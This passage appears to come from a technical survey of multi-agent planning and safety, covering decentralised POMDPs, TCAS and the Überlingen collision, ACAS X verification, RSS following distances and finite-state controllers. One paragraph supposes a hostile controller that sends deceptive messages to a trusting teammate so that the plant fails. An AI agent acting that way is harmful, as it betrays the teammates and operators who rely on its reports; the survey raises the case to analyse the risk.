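In all these models, what the agents do in the world has no effect on whether they can communicate later, but real agents can often affect this. For example, a robot can drive behind a metal shelf that blocks its radio, or take a longer route that keeps it in range. Al-Husseini and colleagues introduced the semi-decentralised POMDP (SDec-POMDP) to cover such cases.

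The model adds a probability distribution over how long each agent must wait until it can next share information. This distribution may depend on the state and on the agents' actions. Agents in contact put their histories on a common "blackboard", read what the others have put there, and follow a joint policy based on its contents. An agent out of contact follows its own local policy and remembers what it sees. Some agents can be in contact while others are not.

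The model reduces to a Dec-POMDP if no agents are ever in contact, and to the single-agent POMDP of free communication if all agents always are. Al-Husseini and colleagues prove that it also covers delayed sharing and the Dec-POMDP-Com. They also show that, despite this added generality, planning is still NEXP-complete, as it is for the Dec-POMDP.

Their exact solver, RS-SDA∗, extends RS-MAA∗. They tested it on standard problems modified so that agents share their histories only in certain situations. The table shows the highest possible expected reward with no, limited and constant contact. The last column shows how much of the gap between no contact and constant contact the limited contact closes.

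| Problem and number of steps | When the two agents share histories | No contact | Limited contact | Constant contact | Gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecTiger, 10 | 75% chance if both listen | 15.18 | 34.72 | 60.51 | 43% |
| FireFighting, 5 | Both fight the same fire | −7.07 | −7.07 | −6.98 | 0% |
| BoxPushing, 4 | Both are in a marked area | 98.59 | 99.56 | 99.56 | 100% |
| Mars, 6 | Both are at or next to the same unfinished survey site | 18.62 | 18.62 | 20.07 | 0% |
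| Mars, 6 | Both are at or next to the same unfinished drill site | 18.62 | 20.06 | 20.07 | 99.6% |
| Medical evacuation, 7 | One has arrived and the other is one cell away | 3.27 | 6.36 | 6.62 | 92% |

The two Mars rows show that the value of communication can depend heavily on where it happens. Contact near the drill sites, which need both rovers at the same time, is worth almost as much as constant contact. Contact near the survey sites, which need only one rover, is worth nothing over six steps.

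In the medical evacuation problem, an aircraft and a ship on a 4 × 4 grid must work together to pick up a patient and then to deliver the patient to a hospital. The aircraft's moves succeed with probability 95% and the ship's with probability 85%. Each agent can tell only whether it has reached its own target. A joint pickup earns 5 points and a joint delivery 12, while an agent that attempts either alone loses 6. The agents can communicate only when one is at the pickup point or hospital and the other is one cell short of it. At the pickup point, the aircraft must also arrive first.

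With six steps, contact hardly matters. The value is 3.18 without it and 3.20 with limited or constant contact. With seven steps, limited contact almost doubles the value, probably because there is just enough time for a delivery if neither agent waits an extra step to be sure the other has arrived. With eight steps, the value is 8.03 without contact, 10.61 with limited contact and 10.88 with constant contact.

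Contact can also speed up planning. With limited contact, RS-SDA∗ solved ten steps of DecTiger in under a second, while RS-MAA∗ needed 271 seconds without contact. But RS-SDA∗ reached its memory limit of 16 GB on eight steps of the evacuation problem, so exact planning is still restricted to short tasks.

These values do not measure how often an agent attempts a pickup alone, so to guarantee safety, a designer would have to define a lone attempt as a bad state and calculate V.

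### What the models assume about messages

Each of these models assumes something different about the timing and reliability of messages:

| Model | Delay | Loss | What determines who shares |
|---|---|---|---|
| COM-MTDP | None | None | The agents choose |
| Dec-POMDP-Com | None | None | The agents choose, and pay for each exchange |
| Delayed sharing | Fixed and known | None | Automatic |
| Common-information approach | Set by a fixed protocol | None from the shared memory | The protocol |
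| Learning to communicate (Liu and colleagues) | None for chosen messages | None | A fixed baseline, plus what the agents choose |
| SDec-POMDP | None while in contact | Contact may be impossible for a time | The state and the agents' actions |

None of them allows for messages that are altered in transit, or for agents that disagree about whether a message arrived. Pynadath and Tambe note that their model could represent noise and delay through the way agents update their beliefs, but their results for free communication assume neither occurs.

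All the models also assume that the agents are honest and give messages the same meaning. Suppose controller 2 sends a 1 to mean "alarm off", but controller 1 reads it as "alarm on". Controller 1 then sets its valve wrongly whenever its own alarm is on, so V is 50%, twice its value without messages. Goldman and Zilberstein assume a shared language and treat how agents might develop one as a separate problem. Agents from different developers, including language-model agents that write to each other in English, may interpret some messages differently.

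Dishonesty can do even more damage. The proof for free communication shows that lying never helps a team whose members all want the same thing, but it doesn't cover a member that wants something else. If controller 1 trusts the messages, a hostile controller 2 can report its alarm correctly and always open its own valve, and the plant then fails in all four cases. Without messages, controller 1 could have limited the risk to 50% by tossing a private coin.

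### What a safe policy does when contact drops

A plan that assumes free communication specifies what to do when every agent has all the observations. It contains no instructions for an agent that has only its own, so the designer has to add a fallback.

In the plant, controller 1's natural fallback is to keep its valve closed if no message arrives. If messages get lost with probability p, independently of the alarms, V is p/4 per hour. With p = 10%, this is 2.5%, and the chance of ten hours without a failure is about 78%, compared with less than 6% without messages. But the losses may depend on the alarms. If a fire that sets off both alarms also burns through the cable, the message is lost exactly when controller 1 needs it, and the risk returns to 25% per hour even if the cable works at all other times.

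No fallback can bring V to zero in the plant, because any hour without a message carries a risk of at least 25%. If the channel may fail, V = 0 requires a plan that always keeps the agents in situations from which they could stay safe without further messages. Once contact drops, it may be too late to reach such a situation.

Suppose two warehouse robots approach a crossing at 2 metres per second, and each needs 1 metre to stop. A robot that brakes only after 0.3 seconds of silence travels 0.6 metres first, so it cannot stop in time if it loses contact less than 1.6 metres from the crossing. A safer rule is that a robot without permission to cross must start braking 1 metre from the crossing, even if contact still seems good.

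The fallback must also be safe if only one robot uses it. Robot 1 may stop receiving messages while robot 2 still receives them and carries on as normal. Reversing on loss of contact could therefore be dangerous, because one robot might reverse while the other drives forward. Under the permission rule for the narrow aisle, stopping before the crossing is safe whatever messages the other robot has received, though the robots may deadlock.

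An aircraft that loses contact with another cannot stop and wait, and whether a turn or a climb is safe depends on what the other aircraft does. The pilots or their software therefore need to agree on a rule before they lose contact.

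## Coordination rules for aircraft and cars, from 2002

Airliners already follow a rule of this kind. The Traffic Alert and Collision Avoidance System (TCAS) is an onboard computer that tells pilots to climb or descend when another aircraft comes too close. It works independently of air traffic control and is meant as a last resort after normal separation has failed. The United States has required it since 1993, and Europe since 2000.

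### How two aircraft choose opposite directions

TCAS sends radio queries to the transponders of nearby aircraft, up to once per second. Each reply contains the other aircraft's altitude, and TCAS calculates the distance from how long the reply takes to arrive. Dividing the distance by the closing speed gives a rough time to the closest approach. Above 20,000 feet, if the aircraft are also close in altitude, TCAS alerts the crew when this time falls below 48 seconds and issues a resolution advisory, such as "climb" or "descend", when it falls below 35 seconds.

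If both aircraft climb or both descend, they may stay at the same altitude and collide. The two computers therefore coordinate over a data link:

1. Before choosing a direction, each computer checks whether the other aircraft has already announced one. If so, it normally takes the opposite.
2. If not, it predicts how much vertical distance a climb and a descent would each produce. It picks the better one, but avoids crossing the other aircraft's altitude if it can get enough distance without doing so.
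3. It sends a message that restricts the other aircraft to the opposite direction, and repeats it every second while the advisory lasts.
4. If both computers choose at the same moment and pick the same direction, the aircraft with the higher transponder address reverses its choice.

The last step works because every transponder has a unique address, so comparing the two addresses is enough to give identical programs different roles.

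A lost message does less harm to aircraft than it did to the generals, because one aircraft can usually avoid a collision by itself if the other keeps flying straight. According to EUROCONTROL's *ACAS Guide* (2025), only one aircraft receives an advisory in 80% of encounters, and both do in 16%.

TCAS also relies on the pilots to react within five seconds and to reach a vertical speed of 1,500 feet per minute with an acceleration of a quarter of g. An aircraft flown this way after a 35-second warning moves about 700 feet up or down before the closest approach, so two that follow opposite advisories end up about 1,400 feet apart.

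### The Überlingen collision

On 1 July 2002 a Tupolev 154 with 69 people on board, flying from Moscow to Barcelona, collided with a Boeing 757 cargo aircraft near Überlingen in southern Germany. The Boeing's two pilots and everyone on the Tupolev died. Both aircraft had working TCAS units of the same version. Germany's Federal Bureau of Aircraft Accidents Investigation (BFU) reconstructed the last minute from flight recorders, radio recordings and the Tupolev's TCAS memory. The table follows BFU's *Investigation Report AX001-1-2/02* (2004):

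| Seconds before the collision | Tupolev | Boeing | Controller in Zurich |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 | Traffic alert | Traffic alert | |
| 43 | | | Tells the Tupolev to descend quickly |
| 36 | Starts to descend; TCAS advises a climb | TCAS advises a descent, and the pilot obeys | |
| 29 | Continues to descend | | Repeats the instruction |
| 22 | | TCAS advises a faster descent | |
| 13 | | Reports a "TCAS descent" by radio | Busy with a third aircraft; does not notice the report |
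| 8 | TCAS advises a faster climb | | |
| 0 | Collision at 34,890 feet | Collision at 34,890 feet | |

Each of the three parties lacked information that another had. The Tupolev's copilot pointed out that the TCAS advisory was to climb, but the instructor in command replied that the controller was guiding them down. The crew did not consider that the Boeing had probably received the opposite advisory. The Boeing's pilot obeyed TCAS, but TCAS could not make the Tupolev's crew do the same.

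The controller did not know about either advisory. TCAS did not transmit them to the ground, and the Boeing's crew reported theirs only 23 seconds after receiving it, partly because the radio frequency was busy. He was working alone at two workstations while a colleague rested. Maintenance had disabled the main telephone lines and his visual conflict warning, and he did not know the warning was off. A controller in Karlsruhe saw the danger two minutes before the collision but could not reach him by phone.

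Either plan would probably have prevented the collision if both aircraft had followed it. The TCAS plan was for the Tupolev to climb and the Boeing to descend. The controller's plan was for the Tupolev to descend while the Boeing stayed at 36,000 feet. His instruction came too late to preserve the required separation, but the Tupolev had dropped about 1,100 feet by the time the paths crossed. The aircraft collided because the Tupolev followed the controller's plan and the Boeing followed the TCAS plan. Two valve controllers can fail in the same way when they come from different designs that each work well.

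The data link had worked as intended, and the two computers had chosen opposite directions. But the crews did not share a rule about whether TCAS or the controller took priority. The international rules told pilots to use their best judgement. The Tupolev's flight manual called the controller's instructions the most important tool for avoiding collisions, though another passage in its operating instructions prohibited manoeuvres against a TCAS advisory. The Boeing's operator based its training on guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which told pilots to follow the advisory. FAA's *Tupolev TU154M and Boeing 757-200* reports that investigators concluded both crews were following the procedures they had been trained to use.

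TCAS could reverse its advisories if a crew did the opposite of what it advised, but only under strict conditions meant to keep the advice from switching back and forth. The aircraft had to be more than 100 feet apart in the new direction. The Tupolev and the Boeing descended at almost the same rate and stayed within 100 feet of each other, so TCAS did not reverse its advisories. Version 7.1 added a rule for two aircraft that are close in altitude and both climbing or both descending. Europe has required this version since December 2015.

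Three months after the accident, the BFU recommended that the International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) require pilots to follow TCAS even if a controller tells them otherwise. Under ICAO's procedures, as quoted in the controllers' guidance page *ACAS*, crews are now to follow an advisory immediately unless doing so would endanger the aircraft. The change gave all crews the same order of priority and needed no new equipment.

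The rule cannot help if TCAS does not detect the other aircraft. In September 2006 a Boeing 737 and an Embraer business jet flew towards each other at the same altitude over Brazil. The Embraer's transponder had stopped working without its crew noticing, so the Boeing's TCAS could not detect the Embraer, and the Embraer's own TCAS went into standby. They collided, and all 154 people on the Boeing died. EUROCONTROL notes that the newer system, ACAS Xa, alerts pilots when a transponder unexpectedly goes into standby.

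### Advice from a table

Katz (2025) reviews ACAS X and TCAS as collision avoidance systems that regulators have accepted. ACAS Xa is the version of ACAS X for large aircraft. *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2025/343* (European Commission, 2025) allows turbine-powered aeroplanes that weigh more than 5,700 kg or may carry more than 19 passengers to use ACAS Xa instead of TCAS 7.1.

TCAS follows rules that engineers wrote by hand. For ACAS X, engineers instead specify a probabilistic model of an encounter and a penalty for each undesirable event, and a computer works out the best advice in advance. The model for vertical advisories describes an encounter by the difference in altitude, the two vertical speeds, the time until the aircraft are close horizontally, and the current advisory. The penalty is very high for coming dangerously close and lower for issuing, strengthening or reversing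 an advisory.

The calculation starts at the moment when the aircraft are close horizontally and works backwards. Let J0(s) be the cost of being in situation s at that moment, which is high if the vertical gap is too small and zero otherwise. The lowest expected cost with k seconds left is then

Jk(s) = min over a of [ C(s, a) + Σs′ P(s′ | s, a) · Jk−1(s′) ]

where C(s, a) is the immediate cost of advisory a. The computer stores the bracketed value for every situation and advisory in a table. During a flight, ACAS X estimates how likely each situation is from its sensor data, averages the stored costs accordingly, and selects the advisory with the lowest average.

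For example, suppose a near-collision carries a penalty of 1,000 and an advisory carries a penalty of 10. If the risk is 2% without an advisory and 0.5% with "climb", the expected penalty is 20 without the advisory and 15 with it, so ACAS X issues it. If the risk without an advisory were only 1%, the expected penalty without it would be 10, and ACAS X would wait.

This calculation avoids the NEXP-hardness of planning for separate agents by planning for only one aircraft. It treats the other as part of the environment, with random changes in vertical speed, so the table comes from an ordinary MDP. The aircraft then coordinates by ruling out the direction that the other has announced over the data link.

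The two aircraft therefore do not need the same software. ICAO's *Amendment 91 to Annex 10 Volume IV* describes ACAS X as fully interoperable with TCAS 7.1, with fewer unnecessary alerts and reversals. ACAS X uses a table and TCAS uses handwritten rules, so they may rate the same situation differently, but the aircraft can still coordinate as long as both use the messages in the same way and their crews obey the instructions.

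### What formal verification proved

The table minimises expected cost, which does not guarantee that every advisory is safe. In *A Formally Verified Hybrid System for the Next-Generation Airborne Collision Avoidance System* (2015), Jean-Baptiste Jeannin and colleagues defined a cylinder around the other aircraft, with a radius of 500 feet and extending 100 feet above and below it. For each type of advisory, they worked out the positions and speeds from which an aircraft that obeys will never enter the cylinder. They proved these results with a theorem prover, a program that checks every step of a proof.

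For example, two aircraft are flying level at the same altitude when one receives advice to climb. Its pilot reacts after five seconds and accelerates upwards at a quarter of g. The aircraft takes another 3.1 seconds to reach 1,500 feet per minute (25 feet per second), gaining 39 feet. It gains the remaining 61 of the required 100 feet in 2.4 seconds. The advice is therefore safe if the aircraft is at least about 10.6 seconds from the cylinder.

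The proof assumes that the other aircraft keeps a constant velocity and that the pilot obeys the advisory within the assumed limits. If the other aircraft also starts to climb at 25 feet per second, the gap may never reach 100 feet. The Tupolev and the Boeing were in a similar position, with both descending. The proof also assumes that the sensor data are correct, whereas the table was designed to allow for sensor errors.

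Jeannin and colleagues compared their safe regions with the advice given by a development version of ACAS X. They found situations in which a pilot who followed the advice could still enter the cylinder. Some of these were less serious than they appear, because ACAS X updates its advice every second and can strengthen or reverse it. They therefore also identified situations from which a later advisory could still restore safety. Their method gave the developers specific cases to examine that random simulations might have missed.

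### A safe following distance

Cars have no equivalent of the TCAS data link that all of them must carry. In 2017 Shai Shalev-Shwartz, Shaked Shammah and Amnon Shashua of the driver-assistance company Mobileye proposed a rule that does without one, in *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars*. Responsibility-Sensitive Safety (RSS) turns five principles of careful driving into formulas:

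- Do not hit the car in front.
- Do not cut in recklessly.
- Give way when necessary, even to a driver who does not have the right of way.
- Be careful where visibility is limited.
- Avoid a crash if you can do so without causing another.

The first principle requires a minimum distance to the car in front. Suppose the front car brakes as hard as it can. In the worst case, the rear car accelerates until its driver or computer responds, and then brakes only as hard as the rule requires. The calculation has three parts:

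1. During the response time ρ, the rear car travels v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ², where v_r is its initial speed and a is its greatest acceleration. Its speed rises to v_r + a·ρ.
2. It then brakes at b and travels another (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ 2b before it stops.
3. The front car, which starts at speed v_f and brakes at up to B, stops after v_f² ÷ 2B.

The rear car therefore needs a gap of at least

d = v_r·ρ + ½·a·ρ² + (v_r + a·ρ)² ÷ 2b − v_f² ÷ 2B

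or zero if this is negative.

Suppose two cars are travelling at 25 metres per second (90 km/h). The rear car takes half a second to respond, may accelerate at up to 2 m/s² during that time, and then brakes at 4 m/s² or more. The front car brakes at no more than 8 m/s². In the worst case, the rear car travels 12.75 metres before it brakes and 84.5 metres while braking, and the front car stops after 39.1 metres. The minimum gap is therefore 12.75 + 84.5 − 39.1, or about 58 metres.

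RSS has a similar formula for sideways distance. A situation is dangerous only if both distances are too short, and RSS specifies how each car must then respond. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues claim that no collisions occur if every road user complies.

In a line of cars in one lane, each car has a safe gap to the car in front and starts its response as soon as the gap becomes too short. The gap is defined so that the car can then stop in time even if the car in front brakes as hard as possible. Cars from separate designers are therefore guaranteed to stop in time if they all follow this rule, without knowing each other's plans or exchanging messages.

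### Compliance, hidden road users and parameters

Human drivers often leave less than 58 metres at 90 km/h, and some swerve into the next lane without looking. Shalev-Shwartz and colleagues accept that no car can always avoid a crash in such traffic, because a car surrounded by others has nowhere to go if one of them drives into it. They therefore make a weaker promise for mixed traffic, that a car following RSS will not cause a crash. This may help settle who was responsible, but it does not bound the violation probability for the passengers.

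The guarantee also depends on what each car's sensors can detect. A distance formula cannot account for an undetected child who runs out from behind a parked van, so RSS requires cars to allow for hidden road users moving at any reasonable speed. Suppose a car might first detect the child 10 metres ahead. With a response time of half a second and braking at 4 m/s², it can stop in time only at speeds up to about 26 km/h. If it can detect the child 20 metres ahead, the limit is about 39 km/h. A car that allowed for every possible movement by hidden road users could hardly drive at all, so somebody must still decide what counts as reasonable.

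The choice of parameters matters just as much. The table changes one assumption at a time in the example with two cars at 90 km/h:

| Assumption | Minimum gap |
|---|---|
| Original values | 58 m |
| Response time of 1 second instead of 0.5 | 78 m |
| Rear car can rely on braking at only 3 m/s² | 86 m |
| Rear car can rely on braking at 8 m/s² | 16 m |
| Front car brakes at no more than 6 m/s² | 45 m |

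Philip Koopman, Beth Osyk and Jack Weast discussed this problem in *Autonomous Vehicles Meet the Physical World* (2019). The braking a car can achieve depends on the road surface, the slope, curves and the car's condition, and may change within a few metres. A car may also know less about the vehicle in front than about itself. Cautious values allow for this uncertainty but reduce the road's capacity. If every car is five metres long, a lane at 90 km/h carries about 1,400 cars per hour with 58-metre gaps and 4,300 with 16-metre gaps. Large gaps also encourage other drivers to cut in.

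Supporters of RSS reply that its parameters make these choices explicit, so that regulators and manufacturers can debate them. IEEE 2846, a standard published in 2022, lists the assumptions developers should consider about other road users, such as how hard they might brake, but does not set their values.

RSS leaves some values open, which can be a problem when different companies build the cars. Suppose the rear car's designer assumes that no car brakes harder than 6 m/s², and so has it keep a gap of 45 metres, while the front car's designer allows braking at 8 m/s². If the front car brakes that hard and the rear car responds as slowly and gently as its own rule permits, the rear car hits it at about 37 km/h, even though both cars have complied with RSS as their designers understood it. To rule this out, the companies need a common upper limit on braking, or a limit high enough to cover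 every car on the road.

Even a common limit does not prevent every collision, because the formula assumes that the front car needs some distance to stop. If the front car hits a concrete wall and stops instantly, a rear car that left 58 metres can still hit it at about 64 km/h.

### Who goes first

Safe distances do not determine who goes first. Two cars that meet in a narrow street can both comply with RSS and still deadlock. At a crossing with four stop signs, a common rule is that the first car to arrive goes first, and that a driver gives way to a car on the right that arrives at the same time. If four cars arrive together, each has another on its right, so all four keep waiting.

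Human drivers usually break a deadlock with a wave or by edging forward. Software needs another method. Two aircraft can compare their transponder addresses, but cars do not routinely exchange such numbers. Each car could instead wait for a short random time and then move if no other car has started. If two start together, both stop and try again. This makes a long deadlock unlikely and is safe if every car can see the others and stop in time.

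*Zero-Shot Coordination among LLM Agents* (Hayler, Chirra and colleagues, 2026) gives cars from Waymo, Tesla and Wayve as an example of independently developed agents that have to coordinate on the road. It also mentions that Waymo's driverless taxis have had trouble with tie-breaking. The resulting standoff keeps cars from making progress, but it becomes a safety problem only if it has a further effect, such as blocking an ambulance.

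A power cut in San Francisco on 20 December 2025 had a similar effect on a larger scale. Many traffic lights, which give all drivers at a crossing the same information about whose turn it is, went dark. Waymo's cars were programmed to treat a dark signal as a four-way stop, but they sometimes asked remote staff to confirm that it was safe to proceed. Waymo reported that its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals that day, but that a surge in requests delayed the replies. Some cars stood still while they waited and added to the congestion. By Waymo's account, this was again a failure of progress, because the cars' safe fallback relied on timely replies from remote staff.

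## Agents with limited memory, from 2005

A car that follows RSS needs almost no memory of what it has seen, because the safe gap depends only on the current speeds. Other tasks do need memory. *Decentralized Planning Using Probabilistic Hyperproperties* (Pontiggia, Macák and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of two robots on a 4 × 4 grid that must reach the same cell, robot 2 before robot 1, without seeing or contacting each other. Each move has a 10% chance of going astray. Robot 1 does best to take a detour near the end to give robot 2 more time, unless robot 1 has already lost time by slipping at an earlier cell, so it has to remember whether it slipped.

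For a fixed number of steps, a table of all possible histories provides enough memory. If the agents run indefinitely, the table would be infinite, and Bernstein and colleagues note in their paper on policy iteration that the best joint policy may need infinitely many memory states. Finding that policy is also undecidable. Madani et al. proved this even for one agent in *On the Undecidability of Probabilistic Planning* (1999), whether the goal is a high discounted reward, a high average reward or avoiding certain states. Pontiggia and colleagues proved it for teams in which each agent sees its own part of the state exactly.

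Chakraborty, Majumdar and colleagues (2026) proved in *Synthesizing POMDP Policies* that if any policy keeps a single agent safe with probability above a given threshold, then a policy with finite memory does too. Two agents, however, may need infinite memory to achieve V = 0, for example if they have to print the run of a Turing machine that never halts or repeats itself.

Designers can avoid these problems by fixing the amount of memory first and then searching for good policies that fit within it. In 2005, Bernstein, Hansen and Zilberstein published an early method of this kind for teams.

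### A controller with six nodes

A finite-state controller is a policy with a fixed number of memory states, which researchers call nodes. Agent i's local controller consists of:

- a finite set of nodes Qi, including a start node;
- action probabilities ψi(ai | qi), the chance of choosing action ai at node qi;
- transition probabilities ηi(qi′ | qi, ai, oi), the chance of moving to node qi′ after action ai and observation oi.

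In a deterministic controller, all these probabilities are 0 or 1.

In DecTiger, the test problem with two doors, each agent hears the tiger on the correct side 85% of the time when both listen. The team earns 20 if both agents open the safe door, and 9 if one opens it while the other listens, according to *An Investigation into Mathematical Programming for Finite Horizon Decentralized POMDPs* (2014). It loses 2 if both listen, 50 if both open the tiger's door, and about 100 if only one does. *Optimal and Approximate Q-value Functions for Decentralized POMDPs* (2011) adds that the agents cannot observe each other's actions, and that the tiger moves to a random door whenever either agent opens one.

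Suppose both agents use this deterministic controller:

| Node | Action | Next node if the clue is "tiger left" | Next node if the clue is "tiger right" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | listen | Left once | Right once |
| Left once | listen | Left twice | Mixed |
| Right once | listen | Mixed | Right twice |
| Left twice | open right door | Start | Start |
| Right twice | open left door | Start | Start |
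| Mixed | listen | Start | Start |

Each agent listens twice, opens a door only if the two clues agree, and then starts again. The probability is 72.25% that both clues are correct and 2.25% that both are wrong. The agents earn an average of 5.19 per three-step round, the highest average any joint policy can achieve in three steps.

### Checking a fixed set of controllers

Once the designer has chosen the controllers, the world and the agents' memories together form a Markov chain, a random process whose next state depends only on its current one. The chain has |S| × |Q1| × … × |Qn| states. Writing q for the list of all the agents' current nodes, the probability of each move is

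Pr(s′, q′ | s, q) = Σa Σo P(s′, o | s, a) · Πi ψi(ai | qi) · ηi(qi′ | qi, ai, oi)

Let v(s, q) be the chance of ever reaching a bad state from world state s and nodes q. It is 1 if s is bad, and 0 if no possible sequence of moves leads to a bad state. In all other cases,

v(s, q) = Σ Pr(s′, q′ | s, q) · v(s′, q′)

where the sum runs over all s′ and q′. This gives one linear equation for each state of the chain, and a computer can solve the whole system in time polynomial in the number of states. For a fixed period of T steps, it can instead start with v = 1 for bad states and v = 0 for all others, and apply the equation T times.

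In DecTiger, the world needs three states: one for each position of the tiger and one to record that an agent has opened the tiger's door. The chain therefore has 3 × 6 × 6 = 108 states. Suppose the game ends once both agents open the right door together. In each round this happens with probability 52.2%, and at least one agent opens the tiger's door with probability 4.45%. Otherwise, with probability 43.35%, they start another round. The chance v that they ever open the tiger's door therefore satisfies

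v = 0.0445 + 0.4335 · v

which gives 7.9%. If the game instead continues for 100 steps, they play 33 full rounds and get through all of them safely with probability 0.9555^33, or about 22%, so V is about 78%.

With 100 world states and three agents that have five nodes each, the chain has 100 × 5³ = 12,500 states, which is easy to handle. Each additional agent with five nodes multiplies this number by five, so six agents give about 1.6 million states and ten give about 977 million. Adding agents often increases the number of world states too, which makes the chain grow even faster.

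Checking whether V = 0 requires no equations, only a search of the chain for a path to a bad state.

The result holds only if the model is correct, every agent runs the controller that the designer checked, and all agents share a clock. If agent 2 starts its controller one step late, agent 1 often opens a door just as agent 2 is listening for its second clue. Opening the door moves the tiger and makes that clue worthless. In the long run, agent 2 opens the tiger's door in about 16% of its rounds instead of 2.25%.

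### Growing controllers and pruning them

Policy iteration searches for good controllers by repeatedly making them larger and then removing the parts they do not need. Bernstein and colleagues start with any set of controllers and repeat three steps:

1. Calculate the expected reward from every combination of world state and nodes, using linear equations like those for v. Later rewards count for less: each step's reward has a weight β times that of the step before, with β below 1.
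2. Carry out an exhaustive backup. For each agent, add a new node for every possible choice of an action and of an existing node to move to after each observation. An agent with |A| actions, |Q| nodes and |Ω| observations gains |A| × |Q|^|Ω| nodes.
3. Remove unnecessary nodes. An agent can do without a node if some random mixture of its other nodes does at least as well for every world state and every combination of the other agents' nodes.

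After t backups, the controllers do at least as well as the best plan for t steps. The algorithm stops once β^(t+1) · Rmax ÷ (1 − β) is at most ε, where Rmax is the largest reward or penalty in a single step. All later rewards together are then too small to matter, so the result is within ε of the best possible value from every starting state. Removing nodes never lowers the value, so it does not weaken this guarantee.

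The controllers outgrow the computer's memory long before this point. In box pushing, where the largest reward is 100, coming within 1 of the best value with β = 0.9 would take 65 rounds. The experiments completed two rounds on a computer with 2 GB of memory. Without pruning, each agent would have had 4,096 nodes after those two rounds, and one more backup would have added about 4.6 × 10^18 more.

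| Test problem | Backups | Nodes per agent without pruning | Nodes per agent with pruning | Value with pruning | Value if agents could pool observations |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DecTiger | 3 | 2,187 | 255 | −98.9 | 59.8 |
| Meeting on a 2 × 2 grid | 2 | 3,125 | 80 | 3.7 | 7.1 |
| Box pushing | 2 | 4,096 | 9 | 12.8 | 183.9 |

When Bernstein and colleagues also adjusted the probabilities at existing nodes, the values rose to 4.78 for the meeting problem and 42.7 for box pushing. DecTiger reached −20, the value agents earn by listening for ever. On the same scale, the six-node controllers above earn 13.4. Good controllers for this problem are therefore small, but the algorithm ran out of memory before finding them.

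### Shared randomness instead of memory

A correlation device is a small random machine that all the agents can see. It moves at random between its own nodes, independently of the world and of what the agents observe. It can be as simple as the shared coin in the two-valve example. A device with two nodes doubles the Markov chain in the example above from 12,500 states to 25,000.

In one example, two agents each choose A or B without being able to tell which of two states the world is in. The team earns R if both choose A in the first state or both choose B in the second, and loses R otherwise. A shared coin makes their choices match, but if each agent has a second memory node, they can alternate in step with the world's state and no longer need the coin.

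The device helps only when memory is limited, because agents with enough nodes can store a good sequence of coin tosses instead. Some fixed sequence must do at least as well as the average over all sequences. Because distant rewards count for little, the designer can choose a sequence that eventually repeats, which a finite number of extra nodes can reproduce. How many extra nodes this takes is an open problem in general.

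Amato, Bernstein and Zilberstein observed the effect in a problem with two can-collecting robots, where a two-node device raised the reward for small controllers but made no difference for larger ones (*Optimizing Memory-Bounded Controllers for Decentralized POMDPs*, 2012; a conference paper from 2007).

### Searching at a fixed size

The 2005 method, bounded policy iteration, keeps the number of nodes fixed and improves one node at a time. It accepts a change only if the result is at least as good for every world state and every node of the other agents. This rule keeps the value from falling, but it blocks many useful changes, such as those that do worse only in situations that never occur.

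Amato and colleagues instead optimised all the controllers together for a known starting situation. They wrote the task as a nonlinear program, which maximises a quantity subject to equations that multiply variables together. The variables are the action probabilities, the transition probabilities and the value of every combination of world state and nodes. One set of constraints makes the values consistent with the probabilities, and another prevents each agent's choices from depending on the other agents' nodes or observations. An exact solution would give the best controllers of the chosen size, but available solvers guarantee only a local optimum, which no small change can improve.

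A test of the method used a radio channel shared by two agents. Agent 1 has a new message to send in 90% of steps and agent 2 in 10%. Each message that gets through earns 1, but if both agents send at once, neither message gets through. With one node per agent, the nonlinear program reached a value of 9.1 in about a second, while bounded policy iteration averaged 4.7. With four nodes, the nonlinear program still reached 9.1 but took more than an hour, while bounded policy iteration averaged 7.9 in five seconds.

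The value 9.1 is exactly what the team earns if agent 1 always sends and agent 2 never does. That may well be the best policy for total reward, but agent 2's messages never get through. If one of those messages could be a fire alarm, the designer would need a separate requirement that it gets through.

In April 2026 Sinha and colleagues tested how much memory agents need, using the search that starts out favouring high but unlikely rewards. Their policies may also change with time. The table shows the expected reward over 100 steps:

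| Memory states per agent | DecTiger | Box pushing | Mars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | −123.0 | 2,228.6 | 252.6 |
| 2 | 120.3 | 2,352.2 | 252.0 |
| 3 | 145.1 | 2,410.7 | 253.9 |
| 4 | 152.0 | 2,421.3 | not tested |

Memory matters greatly in DecTiger, where a single clue is too unreliable to act on. It matters little in the other two problems, although their worlds have many more states. In Mars, agents with two memory states do slightly worse than agents with one. Agents can ignore extra memory, so the best policy with two states is at least as good as the best with one, and the search must have missed a better policy.

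### Converged, near-optimal and safe

Sinha and colleagues prove that their search converges to a joint policy that no agent can improve by changing its own choices at any one step, but such a policy can still be much worse than the best one. In DecTiger, the search with two memory states found policies worth 10.38 for six steps and 15.57 for nine, the same as two and three rounds of the plan with two clues. Repeating that plan for 100 steps takes no extra memory, because an agent has to remember only the first clue in each round and can work out its place in the round from the time step. Over 100 steps the plan is worth 169.3, but the search stopped at a policy worth 120.3. The best known value is 170.9.

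The search can also converge on a policy that is safe but useless. Each update normally moves only part of the way from the old policy to the new one. When Sinha and colleagues removed this limit, the search for DecTiger converged on a reward of exactly −2 per step, the reward for always listening, at every horizon they tested from 6 to 100. Agents that only listen never meet the tiger, so V = 0, but they also never find the treasure.

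A near-optimal policy, on the other hand, can be very dangerous. The plan with two clues earns 99% of the best known reward over 100 steps, but it has a 78% chance of opening the tiger's door at least once. Agents can reduce this risk by collecting more clues per round and opening a door only if all of them agree:

| Plan | Expected reward over 100 steps | Chance of opening the tiger's door |
|---|---|---|
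| Two clues per round | 169.3 | 78% |
| Three clues per round | 120.1 | 16% |
| Four clues per round | 27.6 | 2.0% |
| Always listen | −200 | 0% |

Rarer disasters are even harder to detect from the reward. For 50 steps of DecTiger, two leading solvers found policies worth 80.66 and 81.03. A disaster with a penalty of 100 and a probability of 0.37% would cause a difference of that size. A reader would have to calculate V to tell whether one policy was slightly slow or occasionally catastrophic, because the two values fit either explanation.

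### Limiting the risk directly

A designer could try to reduce the risk by adding a further penalty for the first time an agent opens the tiger's door. Of the four plans in the table, the one with two clues remains the best if this penalty is below about 79. Three clues are best between 79 and 683, and four are best between 683 and about 11,350. Above that, never opening a door is best. A designer who wants V to be at most 5% needs a penalty between 683 and 11,350, but cannot know this without first working out the plans' rewards and risks.

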